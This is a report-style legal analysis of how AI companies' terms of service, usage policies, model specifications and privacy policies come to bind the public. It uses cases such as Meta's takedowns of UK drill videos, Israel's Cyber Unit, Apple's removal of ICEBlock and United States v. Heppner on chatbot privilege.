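# Privately written AI usage policies acting as public rules

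## Company rules for AI and how they come to bind the public

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models write rules for them. Some rules prohibit certain uses by customers, some describe how the model should behave, and some set out when the company will withhold a risky model. The companies draft and amend these rules on their own authority, and public bodies rely on them even though no legislature or agency adopts them.

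California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires developers to embed a hidden mark in the content their systems generate, so that others can trace it. A developer that licenses its system to another firm must also require that firm, by contract, to keep the marking function intact. If the developer learns that the firm has disabled it, the developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the firm must then stop using the system. The state therefore relies on private licences for much of the enforcement. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, take the Act as a sign that policymakers expect a lot from such licences, probably more than contract law will deliver.

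### The documents and whom they address

Developers publish five kinds of document that matter here. They differ in audience, and in what happens when someone departs from them.

| Document | Whom it addresses | Who enforces it | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | The user or business customer | The company, by suspending access or going to arbitration | The company posts a new version, often with 30 days' notice |
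| Usage policy | The user or business customer | The company, by warnings, limits and bans | The company rewrites it |
| Privacy policy | The user, about the company's own handling of data | Regulators and courts, where a statement misleads or data law applies | The company posts a new version |
| Model specification | The model, or people who want to know how it should act | The company, through training and testing | The company revises it when it likes |
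| Safety framework | The company itself | The company's management, unless a statute steps in | The company revises it |

Terms of service are a contract. Anyone who uses ChatGPT as a private individual accepts OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which require users to follow the company's usage policies and any other guidelines it makes available. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, for businesses that build on its Claude models, do the same more formally through incorporation by reference, in which a contract or law gives a separate text legal force by naming it instead of copying it out. The terms incorporate Anthropic's Usage Policy, its list of supported countries and its service-specific terms. A business that breaks the Usage Policy therefore breaks the contract. Anthropic may suspend the business's access if it reasonably believes a violation has occurred, and the business must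 pay any judgment that a third party wins against Anthropic over the violation. The incorporation is dynamic, meaning that the named text can change after the customer has agreed to it.

Both companies can change their terms unilaterally. OpenAI promises at least 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm users. Other changes take effect when the company posts them, and a user who disagrees must stop using the service. For Anthropic's business customers, changes take effect 30 days after posting or notice, or immediately if they respond to new law. Anthropic also promises, on its index of legal terms, an email when the commercial terms or the Usage Policy change. Most disputes under either contract go to private arbitration, so courts rarely have occasion to interpret the companies' rules.

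A privacy policy differs from a company's other rules because it describes what the company does with personal data, and the user promises nothing. OpenAI says users should read its privacy policy but that it "does not form part of these Terms". Which policy applies can depend on the account. VPN Central's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users* reports that Anthropic's July 2026 version covers the consumer plans but not the business services, which are governed by a commercial agreement. Two people who type the same question into Claude may therefore have different assurances about what happens to it.

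Most of the prohibitions are in the usage policy. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, forbids weapons development, real-money gambling, political campaigning and building facial recognition databases without the consent of the people in them, among other things. It also bars customers from automating high-stakes decisions in fields such as housing, employment and migration without human review. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, whose current version the website ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026, combines outright prohibitions with conditions for high-risk uses. For instance, an employer may use Claude to screen job applicants only if a qualified person with authority to change each recommendation reviews it, and the applicant learns that AI was involved. A labour statute could contain the same rule, but here the applicant it protects is not a party to the contract.

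Some clauses apply to government agencies. OpenAI's customers may not use its services for national security, law enforcement or intelligence purposes "without our review and approval". The equivalent clause in OpenAI's *Usage policies* of October 2025 covered national security and intelligence but did not mention law enforcement. Anthropic forbids users to "make or suggest decisions in law enforcement or criminal justice processes", from opening an investigation to granting early release from prison. It also reserves the right to sign separate contracts with government customers where it judges the safeguards sufficient. A police force must therefore ask the company for permission to do what the public policy forbids, and citizens cannot tell from that policy what a particular agency has negotiated.

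The companies enforce their own rules. Anthropic's Safeguards Team monitors use and may warn customers or slow, suspend or end their access. OpenAI lets users appeal its decisions and reviews the appeals itself.

These policies change quickly. OpenAI's changelog lists fourteen revisions between February 2021 and October 2026. The February 2021 revision clarified that customers could not build tools to generate tweets and Instagram posts. The entries are not always informative. The January 2024 entry mentions only greater clarity and more guidance for specific services, but according to press reports cited in Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), OpenAI deleted a line prohibiting "military and warfare" uses that month.

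Developers of open-weight models have no accounts to suspend, because they release the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) for anyone to download and run. Meta, the owner of Facebook, instead puts its restrictions into the licence for its Llama models. The September 2024 licence for Llama 3.2 forbids users to intentionally remove safety measures or to enable "functionality disabled by Meta". Such restrictions can be very broad. The policy for the earlier Llama 2 prohibited using the model in the operation of heavy machinery, a phrase Meta left undefined. Klyman points out that a robotics company using the model to turn spoken instructions into robot commands would plausibly have been in breach.

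A model specification regulates the model's conduct, while the usage policy covers the customer's. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that anyone at the company may propose changes to the Spec, dozens of employees have contributed text, and a group drawn from several departments approves the result. The core of the Spec is a "chain of command" that ranks instructions by source. A hard safety rule overrides a user's request for help making a bomb, but a user who asks for a round of insults as a joke can override the default against abuse. OpenAI wrote the Spec mainly for human readers. It describes behaviour the company intends to reach within about three months, and OpenAI concedes that its released models do not yet fully match it. OpenAI also makes promises in the Spec about its own conduct, including one not to optimise ChatGPT's answers for revenue. Its *Model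 Release Notes* record updates to the Spec in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026, the last partly about how the model should relate to teenagers.

Anthropic, by contrast, wrote its equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), primarily for Claude itself. In it, the company undertakes to report where Claude's behavior departs from its intentions, for example in the "system cards" it publishes about its models. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend and colleagues) puts the document's length at 84 pages. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses it directly in training, both to produce training text and to rank the model's answers. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, but some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. Neither company's specification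 is a contract with anyone. If a model departs from its specification, the remedy is more training or a change to the text. Outsiders can complain only to the extent that the wording is clear enough to show a departure, and researchers have begun to test whether it is.

A safety framework sets rules for the developer itself, so a customer cannot breach it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, covers the risks that the most advanced capabilities bring and the safeguards needed as those risks grow. Unless a statute backs it, such a framework depends largely on the company's willingness to follow it.

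### What surveys of the policies have found

In 2024, Klyman, a researcher at Stanford and Harvard, published the first systematic survey of usage policies. He collected the policies of 30 developers of foundation models, which are large models that others can adapt to many tasks, and listed every distinct use that any of them prohibited, arriving at 127 categories. He then marked which categories appeared in near-identical words in each developer's policies.

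The developers' policies differed widely. Anthropic's policy at the time contained 69 of the categories, OpenAI's and Cohere's 46 each, and that of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates 6. Misinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 policies, while sexual abuse material and other harm to children appeared in 21. Klyman suspects that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to assessments of harm. Only seven policies explicitly banned weapons-related content. These counts reflect wording and are a poor measure of strictness, because all 30 policies forbade illegal content, and a short policy with that clause may cover much of what a long one spells out.

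Two of the Chinese developers in the sample, Baidu and DeepSeek, forbade users to subvert state power or damage the honour of the state. Klyman traces those phrases to Chinese regulatory guidance. Here the companies wrote an existing public rule into their policies, whereas in most of the cases in this report company policy influenced state policy.

Klyman could find out very little about enforcement. In 2023, Stanford researchers assessed ten leading developers for their Foundation Model Transparency Index. According to Klyman's blog post, also titled *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, all ten disclosed which uses they restricted, but only three disclosed how they enforced the restrictions, and two gave users any justification when they did. Disclosure looked better in the next round, in May 2024. Of 14 developers, ten disclosed some high-level detail about enforcement, eight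 disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether users received a justification. The improvement is hard to measure because the two rounds covered different numbers of companies, and disclosing that appeals exist does not show how many succeed. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its policy on prohibited uses of generative AI.

A more recent survey, by the law professors John Newman and Andres Sawicki, covered 100 sets of terms for generative AI products. Equitable Growth's *Terms and conditions for generative AI users outline a new legal framework*, a summary from August 2026, reports that 96 percent of the contracts let the provider change the terms without users' consent. In 42 percent, the provider did not have to inform users of changes in any meaningful way, so the 30 days' notice that OpenAI and Anthropic offer for many changes is better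 than what much of the market offers. About 70 percent of the contracts made users promise to pay if their use of the service led to copyright claims against the provider.

Klyman also objected that these companies had not been chosen democratically to decide what people may do with a general-purpose technology. The later comparison of cases discusses this question of legitimacy.

### How far the texts bind as contracts

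A company can prohibit a use of its AI without being able to win a lawsuit over it. Henderson and Lemley, a computer scientist at Princeton and a law professor at Stanford, noted in 2024 that no developer had yet sued for damages or an injunction over its use restrictions. The only sanction they found was account suspension. Developers could have brought good test cases. Almost all licences for open image generators such as Stable Diffusion prohibited sexual images of people without their consent, and many users made such images anyway. The San Francisco City Attorney filed the civil suit that followed, and the developers did not take part.

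Cost is surely part of the explanation, but Henderson and Lemley think the law itself is the larger obstacle.

A contract requires agreement, and most American courts hold that a user who continues past a conspicuous link to the terms has accepted them. ChatGPT displayed such a link when the two authors checked, and Claude made users accept its terms before opening an account. Agreement is harder to establish for open-weight models, since people re-upload them with the licence altered or missing, and someone who downloads such a copy may never have agreed to anything. Courts also hesitate when no account is involved. In *Meta Platforms v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal court in California rejected the claim that Bright Data had breached Meta's terms by collecting public data from Facebook and Instagram without logging in.

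The developer may also have no copyright to license. A licence gives permission to do something that would otherwise infringe a right, usually copyright. Henderson and Lemley argue that model weights are probably functional artefacts that copyright doesn't cover, and that a model's output generally has no copyright either because it has no human author. If they are correct, users don't need the permission an open-weight licence grants, and its conditions lose their usual legal basis.

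The developer could fall back on a claim for breach of contract, but that claim may be preempted. Federal copyright law displaces state-law rights equivalent to copyright, and contract law in the United States is state law. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court held that a simple two-party contract survives preemption because a contract, unlike copyright, requires an agreement. Many courts still follow that decision. Others, in the federal circuits that include New York and Ohio and perhaps the one that includes California, have become more willing to reject contract claims that amount to a private copyright, so the outcome may depend on where the developer sues.

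Even a valid contract binds only the people who made it. If a user posts a model's output online, a stranger who copies it has no contractual duty to the developer. Anti-hacking law does not make the developer's terms binding on that stranger either. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), someone with lawful access to a public website does not commit computer fraud merely by breaking its terms.

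The argument is stronger against some rules than others. Clauses against training a competing model look weakest, because they restrain competition and come closest to inventing a copyright. A narrow, specific ban on a harmful use is more likely to hold up in court, particularly against a customer who clicked "accept". The argument also matters much less for models that run on the company's own servers. OpenAI and Anthropic can close an account without going to court, and Henderson and Lemley accept that such terms are more enforceable in practice. Businesses tend to comply in any case, to avoid the legal risk. The article most undermines the idea that a licence can govern open-weight models after release, which is awkward for a state that requires developers to put safeguards into licences. Its conclusions are still predictions, because courts had hardly considered these questions when it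 was written.

They do not entirely regret that these terms are weak. Some company rules chill honest safety research or protect market power, and a company has more reason to enforce a clause that protects its business than one that protects the public. They recommend that "statutory provisions, not private fiat" separate good uses of AI from bad ones, because legislation at least goes through a political process. They acknowledge that if the terms fail, statutes cannot replace them in some areas, because the First Amendment prevents American legislatures from banning some hate speech and disinformation that a company may refuse to provide.

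### Five routes to public force

The enforceability of a text between a company and its customer does not settle what the text can do in other hands. A clause that could never support a lawsuit by its author may still tell a judge what the author knew, or give an official something to point to. Company rules acquire public force by five routes:

1. An official asks the company to apply its own rule, and the company removes a user or a piece of content by contract where the official might have needed a legal power.
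2. A court treats the text as a fact, for instance about what a user could expect to stay private, and that fact settles a legal right.
3. A litigant puts the text forward as proof that the company was at fault, or the company puts it forward in its own defence.
4. A statute makes the company keep to what it has published, or attaches legal duties to it.
5. Officials rely on the text because no law covers the matter.

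A state that wants to buy a model sometimes refuses to be bound by the supplier's usage policy and instead uses its own powers against the supplier.

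## Officials who ask companies to enforce the companies' own rules

An official who wants material taken off the internet can go to court, if a statute allows it, and prove that the material is illegal. It is often easier to write to the company that hosts the material and point out that it seems to break the company's own rules, which usually forbid more than the law does. If the company's staff review the material and agree, they delete it or close the account under the contract the user accepted. The notice sent to the user cites a breach of the rules and may not mention the official. The user has no official order to appeal, and no judge decides whether the material was lawful.

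Officials could also ask AI companies to enforce their usage policies, because these too forbid some lawful activities, such as political campaigning. The best-documented cases so far come from social networks and app stores, which have had such rules for longer.

### A drill video and the London police

In January 2022 an Instagram account with fewer than 1,000 followers posted 21 seconds of "Secrets Not Safe", a new drill track by the rapper Chinx (OS). Drill is a kind of rap popular among young Black people in London, whose performers describe local street violence in the first person and often boast about it. The Metropolitan Police emailed Meta, which owns Instagram, and asked it to review everything containing the track. The police feared that the track would provoke retaliation between gangs but did not allege that it broke any law.

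The details are public because Meta referred the case to the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions and whose rulings on individual posts are binding. According to the Board's *UK drill music* (2022), Meta classed the clip as a "veiled threat", which under its internal guidance requires two signals. The first must come from the content itself, such as a reference to past violence, and these lyrics referred to a shooting in 2017. The second is confirmation from the target, or from someone with local knowledge, that the content could be threatening. The police can give that confirmation, and in this case it came from the same force that had reported the clip.

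Meta removed the clip. The user appealed, although Meta's system should not have allowed appeals of decisions by its specialist teams, and an ordinary reviewer found no violation and restored the clip. Eight days later, after a second police request, Meta took it down again. Staff also removed 52 other posts containing the track, and Meta's matching software deleted another 112 over the following months. One of the 52 was the rapper's own post, and its removal put his account over Meta's limit for violations, so Meta disabled the account. Meta later deleted it permanently while the Board's case was still open. Meta never told the user who had posted the clip that the police were involved.

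The Board ordered Meta to restore the clip. It accepted that the lyrics referred to real violence but found no evidence that a five-year-old shooting made them a credible threat in 2022. Meta had no report from anyone who felt threatened, and the full track was still on streaming services, with no sign that it had led to violence. Meta had also misread some of the slang, taking "mash" to mean cannabis, while the Board's experts read it as a gun. The Board conceded that reasonable people might still differ over the clip. Its larger objection was that outsiders had to rely on Meta's "say-so" that it judged police reports independently, because they could not check the claim.

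The Board used Britain's freedom of information law to find out how common such requests were. According to corrected figures from January 2023, the police made 992 requests to social media and streaming companies between June 2021 and May 2022, all concerning drill music. The requests led to 879 removals (89 percent). Meta's platforms accounted for 28 of the requests and 24 of the removals. The police had first reported 286 requests, so they do not seem to have kept a careful count.

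Such a high removal rate could mean that companies defer to the police, or that the police report only clear breaches. The Board could not tell which, partly because Meta declined to provide its data on such requests. But reporting only clear breaches would not explain why every request concerned one genre, since plenty of other music is violent too. The Board saw a serious risk that the police were singling out young Black men and that Meta was amplifying the bias.

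The Board made seven non-binding recommendations. It asked Meta to require officials to fill in a standard form naming the rule at issue and the evidence for a breach. It also asked Meta to publish the number of officials' requests by country and agency, including those Meta refuses, and to check its responses for bias. The Board wanted users to be able to appeal to it against decisions by Meta's specialist teams, and wanted Meta to preserve accounts involved in open cases. It also asked Meta to publish its two-signal test and to recognise artistic expression in its statement of values.

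In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta marked the recommendation on publishing figures as partly implemented and complete, with no further updates to come. It cited case studies and two sets of reports that count government requests, one for European Union member states and one for Türkiye. Neither set covers Britain, so anyone who wants to know how many requests the Metropolitan Police send to Meta still has to ask the police.

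### Why Israel's court let the practice continue

London's requests came from an ordinary police force, but Israel has a specialised office for making them, the Cyber Department of the State Attorney's Office, often called the Cyber Unit. A 2017 law lets its lawyers ask a judge to block certain sites, including those for illegal gambling and drug dealing. The law does not cover incitement to violence or racism, and bills that would have given courts broader powers to remove content failed. The Department instead reports posts containing such incitement to the platforms.

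The Department's internal procedure allows it to report a post only if the post appears to be a crime under Israeli law and breaks the platform's terms. There must also be some further reason to act, such as the post's severity or likely spread, and the Department must conclude that the case for a report outweighs freedom of expression. The Department sent 2,241 reports in 2016 and 19,606 in 2019, when platforms removed about 90 percent of the posts it reported. Facebook received 87 percent of the reports in 2018, and the state said about 99 percent concerned terrorism and incitement.

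Two civil rights groups, Adalah and the Association for Civil Rights in Israel, asked Israel's Supreme Court to stop the reports because no statute authorised them. In *Adalah Legal Center for Arab Minority Rights in Israel v. State Attorney's Office* (2021), the court rejected the petition, but it also rejected the state's main defence, that a voluntary report involves no governmental power.

Deputy President Hanan Melcer, who wrote the leading opinion, held that the reports were governmental acts and needed a legal basis. He reasoned that an agency that deals with a platform constantly and can act against it in other ways is in a different position from a private person who clicks "report". Even the Department's founder, Haim Vismonski, had written that platforms cooperate partly because they fear new legislation.

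Melcer found authority for the reports in section 32 of Israel's Basic Law: The Government, which lets the government do anything in the state's name that the law does not assign to another authority. This residual power cannot justify infringing a basic right, so the outcome depended on whether the reports infringed freedom of expression. Melcer held that the petitioners had not proved it. The platforms made the final decision, and the petitioners had neither joined them to the case nor shown that they did not exercise independent judgment. The petitioners also had not produced a lawful post of their own that disappeared because of the Department. Some of the posts may have come from bots, which have no constitutional rights. President Esther Hayut agreed that the reports were governmental acts, but she would have dismissed the petition because of these gaps without deciding whether the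 Department had authority.

Melcer also had to address a 1951 case in which an education official "requested" that private schools not employ a certain teacher. The court had treated the request as an order because schools would naturally give in. Melcer thought platforms were different because they are powerful multinationals and because the Department's procedure forbids it to demand removal. The distinction is fair in principle, but since platforms remove nine in ten of the posts the Department reports, the court needed evidence about how they actually decide, and it had none.

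The petitioners could hardly have supplied the missing examples without knowing which posts the Department had reported. Melcer listed the lack of records of those posts among the faults the state should correct, and the practice survived partly because the state had not documented it. He also called for fuller transparency reports, publication of the procedure, and some form of oversight after the fact, and he urged the state to consider detailed legislation. The legal scholars Shadmy and Shany (2021) called the decision significant but deeply flawed.

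### Persuasion and coercion in American law

Americans call informal official pressure on private companies "jawboning". The First Amendment restricts the government, while a company such as Apple may generally choose what to carry. Someone who loses an app or an account because of such pressure therefore has to sue the officials. Two Supreme Court decisions from 2024 govern these suits.

In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, the gun rights group alleged that Maria Vullo, while head of New York's financial regulator, had offered to be lenient about unrelated violations by the insurer Lloyd's if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. Officials may criticise speech and try to persuade others to stop supporting it, but they may not coerce them into doing so. Conduct is coercive if,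 in context, someone could reasonably understand it as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Judges consider the official's tone and legal powers, whether the official mentioned consequences, and how the recipient took the message.

In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and five social media users sued, claiming that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that they lacked standing, so it did not decide whether the officials had coerced the platforms. The plaintiffs had not shown that particular officials caused particular platforms to restrict their posts, or were likely to do so again. The platforms had their own policies on such posts and had begun enforcing them before many of the officials' contacts with them.

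The company's rule therefore helps the official in court, because the more closely a request fits the rule, the easier it is to argue that the company would have acted anyway. Melcer's reliance on the platforms' discretion had much the same effect in Israel.

### ICEBlock and Eyes Up

ICEBlock was an iPhone app that let people alert other users within five miles when they saw agents from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US deportation agency. Its developer, Joshua Aaron, designed the alerts to disappear after four hours. CNN covered the app in June 2025, and officials soon began to talk about prosecution. Aaron's complaint, which the digital rights group EFF published as *Amended Complaint* (2026), quotes Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem suggesting that creating or using the app "looks like obstruction of justice". ICEBlock had more than 1.14 million users by the time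 Apple removed it on 2 October, according to AEI's *Free Speech, Jawboning, and Aaron v. Bondi*.

Attorney General Pam Bondi took credit that day, telling Fox News, "We reached out to Apple today demanding they remove the ICEBlock ...", as quoted in MediaPost's *Trump Admin Battles ICEBlock Creator Over App Store Ouster*.

Apple described its decision as a matter of safety, citing "information we've received from law enforcement about the safety risks" in a statement that Tsai (2025) reproduces in *ICEBlock Removed From the App Store*. The previous month, a gunman had attacked an ICE office in Dallas. But the rule Apple cited to the developers, according to AppleInsider's *ICE monitoring app takedowns violated the First Amendment*, was guideline 1.1.1, which prohibits "defamatory, discriminatory, or mean-spirited content". That wording does not readily describe a map of where agents have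 been seen.

Apple might have removed ICEBlock without being asked. Tsai, who writes a blog about Apple software, was surprised that the app had lasted so long, because Apple already refused apps that let drivers share the locations of drink-driving checkpoints. The removal mattered more than it would have for most apps because ICEBlock had no website or Android version. People who had already installed it could keep it but would get no updates.

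Apple repeated its safety rationale in a July 2026 letter to Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, who disputes it and wants an independent review, according to Alvarado (2026) in *Apple Faces Scrutiny for Removing Apps Alerting Users to ICE Operations*. Apple acknowledged that the administration had raised some of the concerns behind the decision, according to Sellers (2026) in *Apple says it removed the ICEBlock app over fears of agents' safety*.

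Aaron sued the officials in December 2025. The government asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that nothing its officials said amounted to a threat. Aaron replied that Bondi had publicly presented the removal as compliance with her demand, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Aaron v. Bondi*. The suit was still open in November 2026.

By then a court had ruled in a similar case. In October 2025 Apple had also removed Eyes Up, an archive of videos of ICE operations. Its creator, Mark Hodges, says it shows no live locations. Facebook had disabled Kassandra Rosado's group, "ICE Sightings – Chicagoland". Hodges's company and Rosado sued together, and in April 2026 Judge Jorge Alonso of the federal court in Chicago granted a preliminary injunction.

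*The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, gives Alonso's three reasons for tracing the removals to the government. Facebook and Apple had earlier reviewed the group and the app and decided that they met the rules. Both companies reversed themselves immediately after officials contacted them, and the officials then boasted about it. These facts overcame the objection that had defeated the plaintiffs in *Murthy*.

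On coercion, Alonso relied on *Backpage.com v. Dart*, a 2015 appeals court decision about an official who had no power to act against the companies he wrote to. According to an extract from the opinion on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, such an official can still coerce by making demands instead of requests and by hinting that the recipient may be an accomplice to a crime. Alonso found that Bondi and Noem had done this. In a passage quoted in Reason's *Judge Says DOJ and DHS Likely Coerced Tech Firms* (2026), he wrote that their statements might not be direct threats but were "intimations of a threat".

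The government settled in November 2026 and agreed to make the injunction permanent, according to The Indianapolis Focal's *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026). Alonso's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* bars officials from taking any action, "formal or informal", to pressure Facebook into suppressing Rosado's group. It leaves the companies free to apply their rules as they choose. Apple had already refused Hodges's appeal under guideline 1.1.1. When the case settled, Eyes Up was available from its own website and Google's store.

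The plaintiffs had unusually good evidence. If Bondi had sent a polite private email, as the London police did, and said nothing on television, a judge would have had far less to link her to the removals. The ruling also came at a preliminary stage, and no other court has to follow it.

### The senators' letter about Grok

On 9 January 2026 the Democratic US senators Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps under their app store rules. Users of the social network X had been getting its built-in chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised images of real women and children. Wyden's office described the activity as "likely illegal" in *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*.

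The senators nonetheless claimed that the companies' own terms required action, and that ignoring X's conduct "would make a mockery of your moderation practices", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Apple, Google Pressured to Ban Musk's X, Grok Apps*. Neither Apple nor Google immediately responded to requests for comment, according to Reuters' *Democratic senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off app stores* (2026).

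The senators were asking two companies to use their contracts with a third to control what its AI model produced. Removing X would have cut off new users who wanted only to read or post messages, as well as those who wanted to misuse Grok.

Under *Vullo*, the senators' letter still looks like persuasion, even though it told the companies that they "must" act. Three senators from the minority party cannot prosecute Apple or change its legal duties by themselves. Bondi, by contrast, ran the Justice Department when she made her demand, and her colleagues had already spoken of prosecuting people connected with the app. The senators also published their request and their reasons, so X and its users could answer them. The London police would not let the Oversight Board publish their request or their comment on the case.

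### The defence of official requests

Israel's government made the fullest case for the practice in *Adalah*. It argued that posts can spread before a court has time to sit, and that the people behind them may be anonymous or abroad, beyond the court's reach. It also argued that anyone may report a breach of a platform's rules, so it would be strange to bar officials from doing so when they often know things about a threat that the platform's staff do not. Israel could also point to Europe, where a 2016 arrangement between the European Union and several large platforms relies on similar reporting, and the police agency Europol has express legal authority to make such referrals.

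When an image shows the sexual abuse of a child or a post calls for an attack that night, the need for speed justifies removing the material first and reviewing the decision afterwards. But it does not justify skipping the review, or hiding the official's role from the user once the danger has passed.

Companies treat reports from officials differently from those of ordinary users, so the claim that anyone may report a breach is weaker than it sounds. Several platforms give Israel's Cyber Department the status of a "reliable reporter" and look at its reports first. No Instagram user had reported the drill clip, and the police email went straight to specialists. Meta defends this by saying, correctly, that its ordinary reviewers lack the context the police provide, but the user had no chance to dispute that context.

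Critics mainly object that the state gets a result it could not lawfully order. The London police identified no offence. Israel's parliament had not given courts the power to remove most of the material the Cyber Department reports. In the United States, an order to suppress ICEBlock would have had to overcome the First Amendment's strong presumption against stopping speech in advance. The company's right to refuse is supposed to answer this objection, but a company that depends on the government's goodwill may not want to refuse.

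In 2020, an Israeli government commission on online abuse of public servants proposed a compromise, which Melcer quoted. The commission thought a state request carried much more weight than a citizen's, and wanted officials to make one only in exceptional cases that involved a criminal offence. That test would have excluded the drill request. It would allow most of the Cyber Department's reports, if the Department describes them accurately, though prosecutors would still decide for themselves what counts as a crime. Whether it would allow the ICEBlock request depends on whether the allegations of obstruction had any legal basis, which officials did not have to prove before Apple removed the app.

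## Courts that let a company's terms decide a person's rights: United States v. Heppner

A company's text can affect someone's rights without the company doing anything. A federal judge in New York relied on Anthropic's privacy policy when he ruled that prosecutors could read Bradley Heppner's exchanges with the company's chatbot, Claude. Anthropic took no part in the fraud case against Heppner, and the FBI found the exchanges on his own devices.

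### Thirty-one documents made with Claude

Prosecutors accused Heppner, a financial executive, of defrauding investors in GWG Holdings of more than $150 million. After he received a grand jury subpoena and learned he was the target of the investigation, he used Claude to write reports on the defences he might raise. His lawyers had not suggested this, but he later shared the reports with them. FBI agents searched his home in November 2025 and seized about 31 of these documents. His lawyers claimed attorney-client privilege, which lets people keep confidential conversations with their lawyers out of evidence, and the prosecutors agreed not to read the documents until a judge ruled.

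Judge Jed Rakoff ruled for the government on 10 February 2026 and gave his reasons a week later in *United States v. Heppner* (2026). As far as he knew, no American court had decided the question before. In May a jury convicted Heppner of securities fraud, wire fraud and other offences, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *US v. Heppner, 25 Cr. 503* (2025).

The privilege has three elements. The communication must be between a client and a lawyer, the client must have intended it to be confidential and kept it confidential, and its purpose must be to obtain or provide legal advice. Rakoff found that the documents lacked "at least two, if not all three".

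On the first element, the judge found that Claude is not a lawyer, and "that alone disposes of Heppner's claim of privilege". He rejected the suggestion that using Claude is more like using a word processor, because using a word processor does not create privilege either. He added that every recognised privilege depends on a trusting relationship between people, such as that between a client and a licensed professional who owes duties and can face discipline.

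The judge cited Anthropic's privacy policy in holding that Heppner could not reasonably have expected his exchanges with Claude to stay confidential.

Rakoff thought the third element was a closer question. Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude for the "express purpose of talking to counsel". But Heppner had acted on his own initiative, so Rakoff asked whether he was seeking legal advice from Claude itself. Rakoff held that he was not, because Claude disclaims giving legal advice. As evidence, he cited an exchange in which prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, and it replied that it was not a lawyer and recommended consulting one.

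The prosecutors had also cited the May 2023 version of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's model specification, in which Anthropic told the model to choose the answer that least gave the impression of specific legal advice and to suggest asking a lawyer instead. Rakoff did not mention it, though model specifications have since become evidence in other suits, including *Raine v. OpenAI*. The constitution had one advantage over the government's test question, because Anthropic had published it well before Heppner used Claude, while Rakoff did not record when the prosecutors put their question or which version of Claude answered it. Neither piece of evidence settles what Heppner wanted, since a person can seek legal advice from a source that disclaims giving it, and a report on defence strategy looks a lot like legal advice.

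Heppner also relied on the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. Rakoff read binding appeals court decisions as limiting the doctrine to material prepared by lawyers or at their request. Heppner's lawyers conceded that they had not directed him to use Claude, and that the documents had affected their strategy but did not reflect it when he made them. Rakoff wrote that if they had directed him, Claude might arguably have counted as a lawyer's agent, as can an accountant hired by a lawyer to help with a case.

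### What the privacy policy contributed

Rakoff reasoned that the exchanges were not confidential because Heppner had communicated with a third party's platform and because Claude's users consent to Anthropic's privacy policy. He noted that, under the policy, Anthropic collects users' inputs and Claude's outputs, uses them to train Claude, and may disclose them to third parties, including "governmental regulatory authorities". He concluded that the policy put users on notice that Anthropic might disclose their data in connection with litigation even without a subpoena. He also cited a ruling from the previous month, in copyright litigation against OpenAI, that users lack substantial privacy interests in conversations that they voluntarily disclose to a chatbot and that its operator keeps.

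Rakoff used the policy as evidence of what a user could expect, and he decided a legal element based on that expectation. He did not enforce the policy against Heppner as a contract.

This part of the ruling made no difference to whether Heppner's conversations with Claude were privileged, since he had already lost on the first element. It mattered more for an argument his lawyers raised in passing at the hearing, that the documents contained information they had given him. A lawyer's advice to a client is privileged from the start, so the question is whether the client gave up the privilege by typing the advice into a chatbot, rather than whether the chatbot is a lawyer. Rakoff wrote in a footnote that even if some of the information was privileged, Heppner had given up that protection by typing it into Anthropic's chatbot, as he would have by telling any other outsider. He added that Anthropic's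 policy gave Heppner no reason to expect the information to stay confidential.

The footnote may be the most important part of the opinion, because many more people are likely to paste a lawyer's email into a chatbot than to claim that the chatbot is their lawyer. The footnote rests on little evidence. Mukhi, Kolodner and colleagues (2026) write in *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI*, a memorandum from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, that the court did not consider how prominent Anthropic's disclosures were, whether Heppner had opted out of training, or whether anyone at Anthropic would ever have read his conversations.

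### Which version of the policy applied

Rakoff cited the version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2025) that took effect on 19 February 2025. It lists data "that our users or crowd workers provide" among the sources of training material, but in the next section Anthropic promised not to train its models on users' inputs or outputs unless a conversation was flagged for a safety review, a user reported the material to the company, or a user had explicitly opted in. Rakoff did not mention this promise. Under that version, most people's conversations were not used to train models unless they opted in, and a user who read the whole document would have been reassured about training.

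Anthropic then reversed the default, announcing in August 2025 that it would train on consumers' conversations unless they opted out. MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025) reported that existing users had until 28 September to choose. Their choice covered new conversations and any old ones they resumed. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025), written for a project that tracks changes to online terms, dates the new policy to 25 September.

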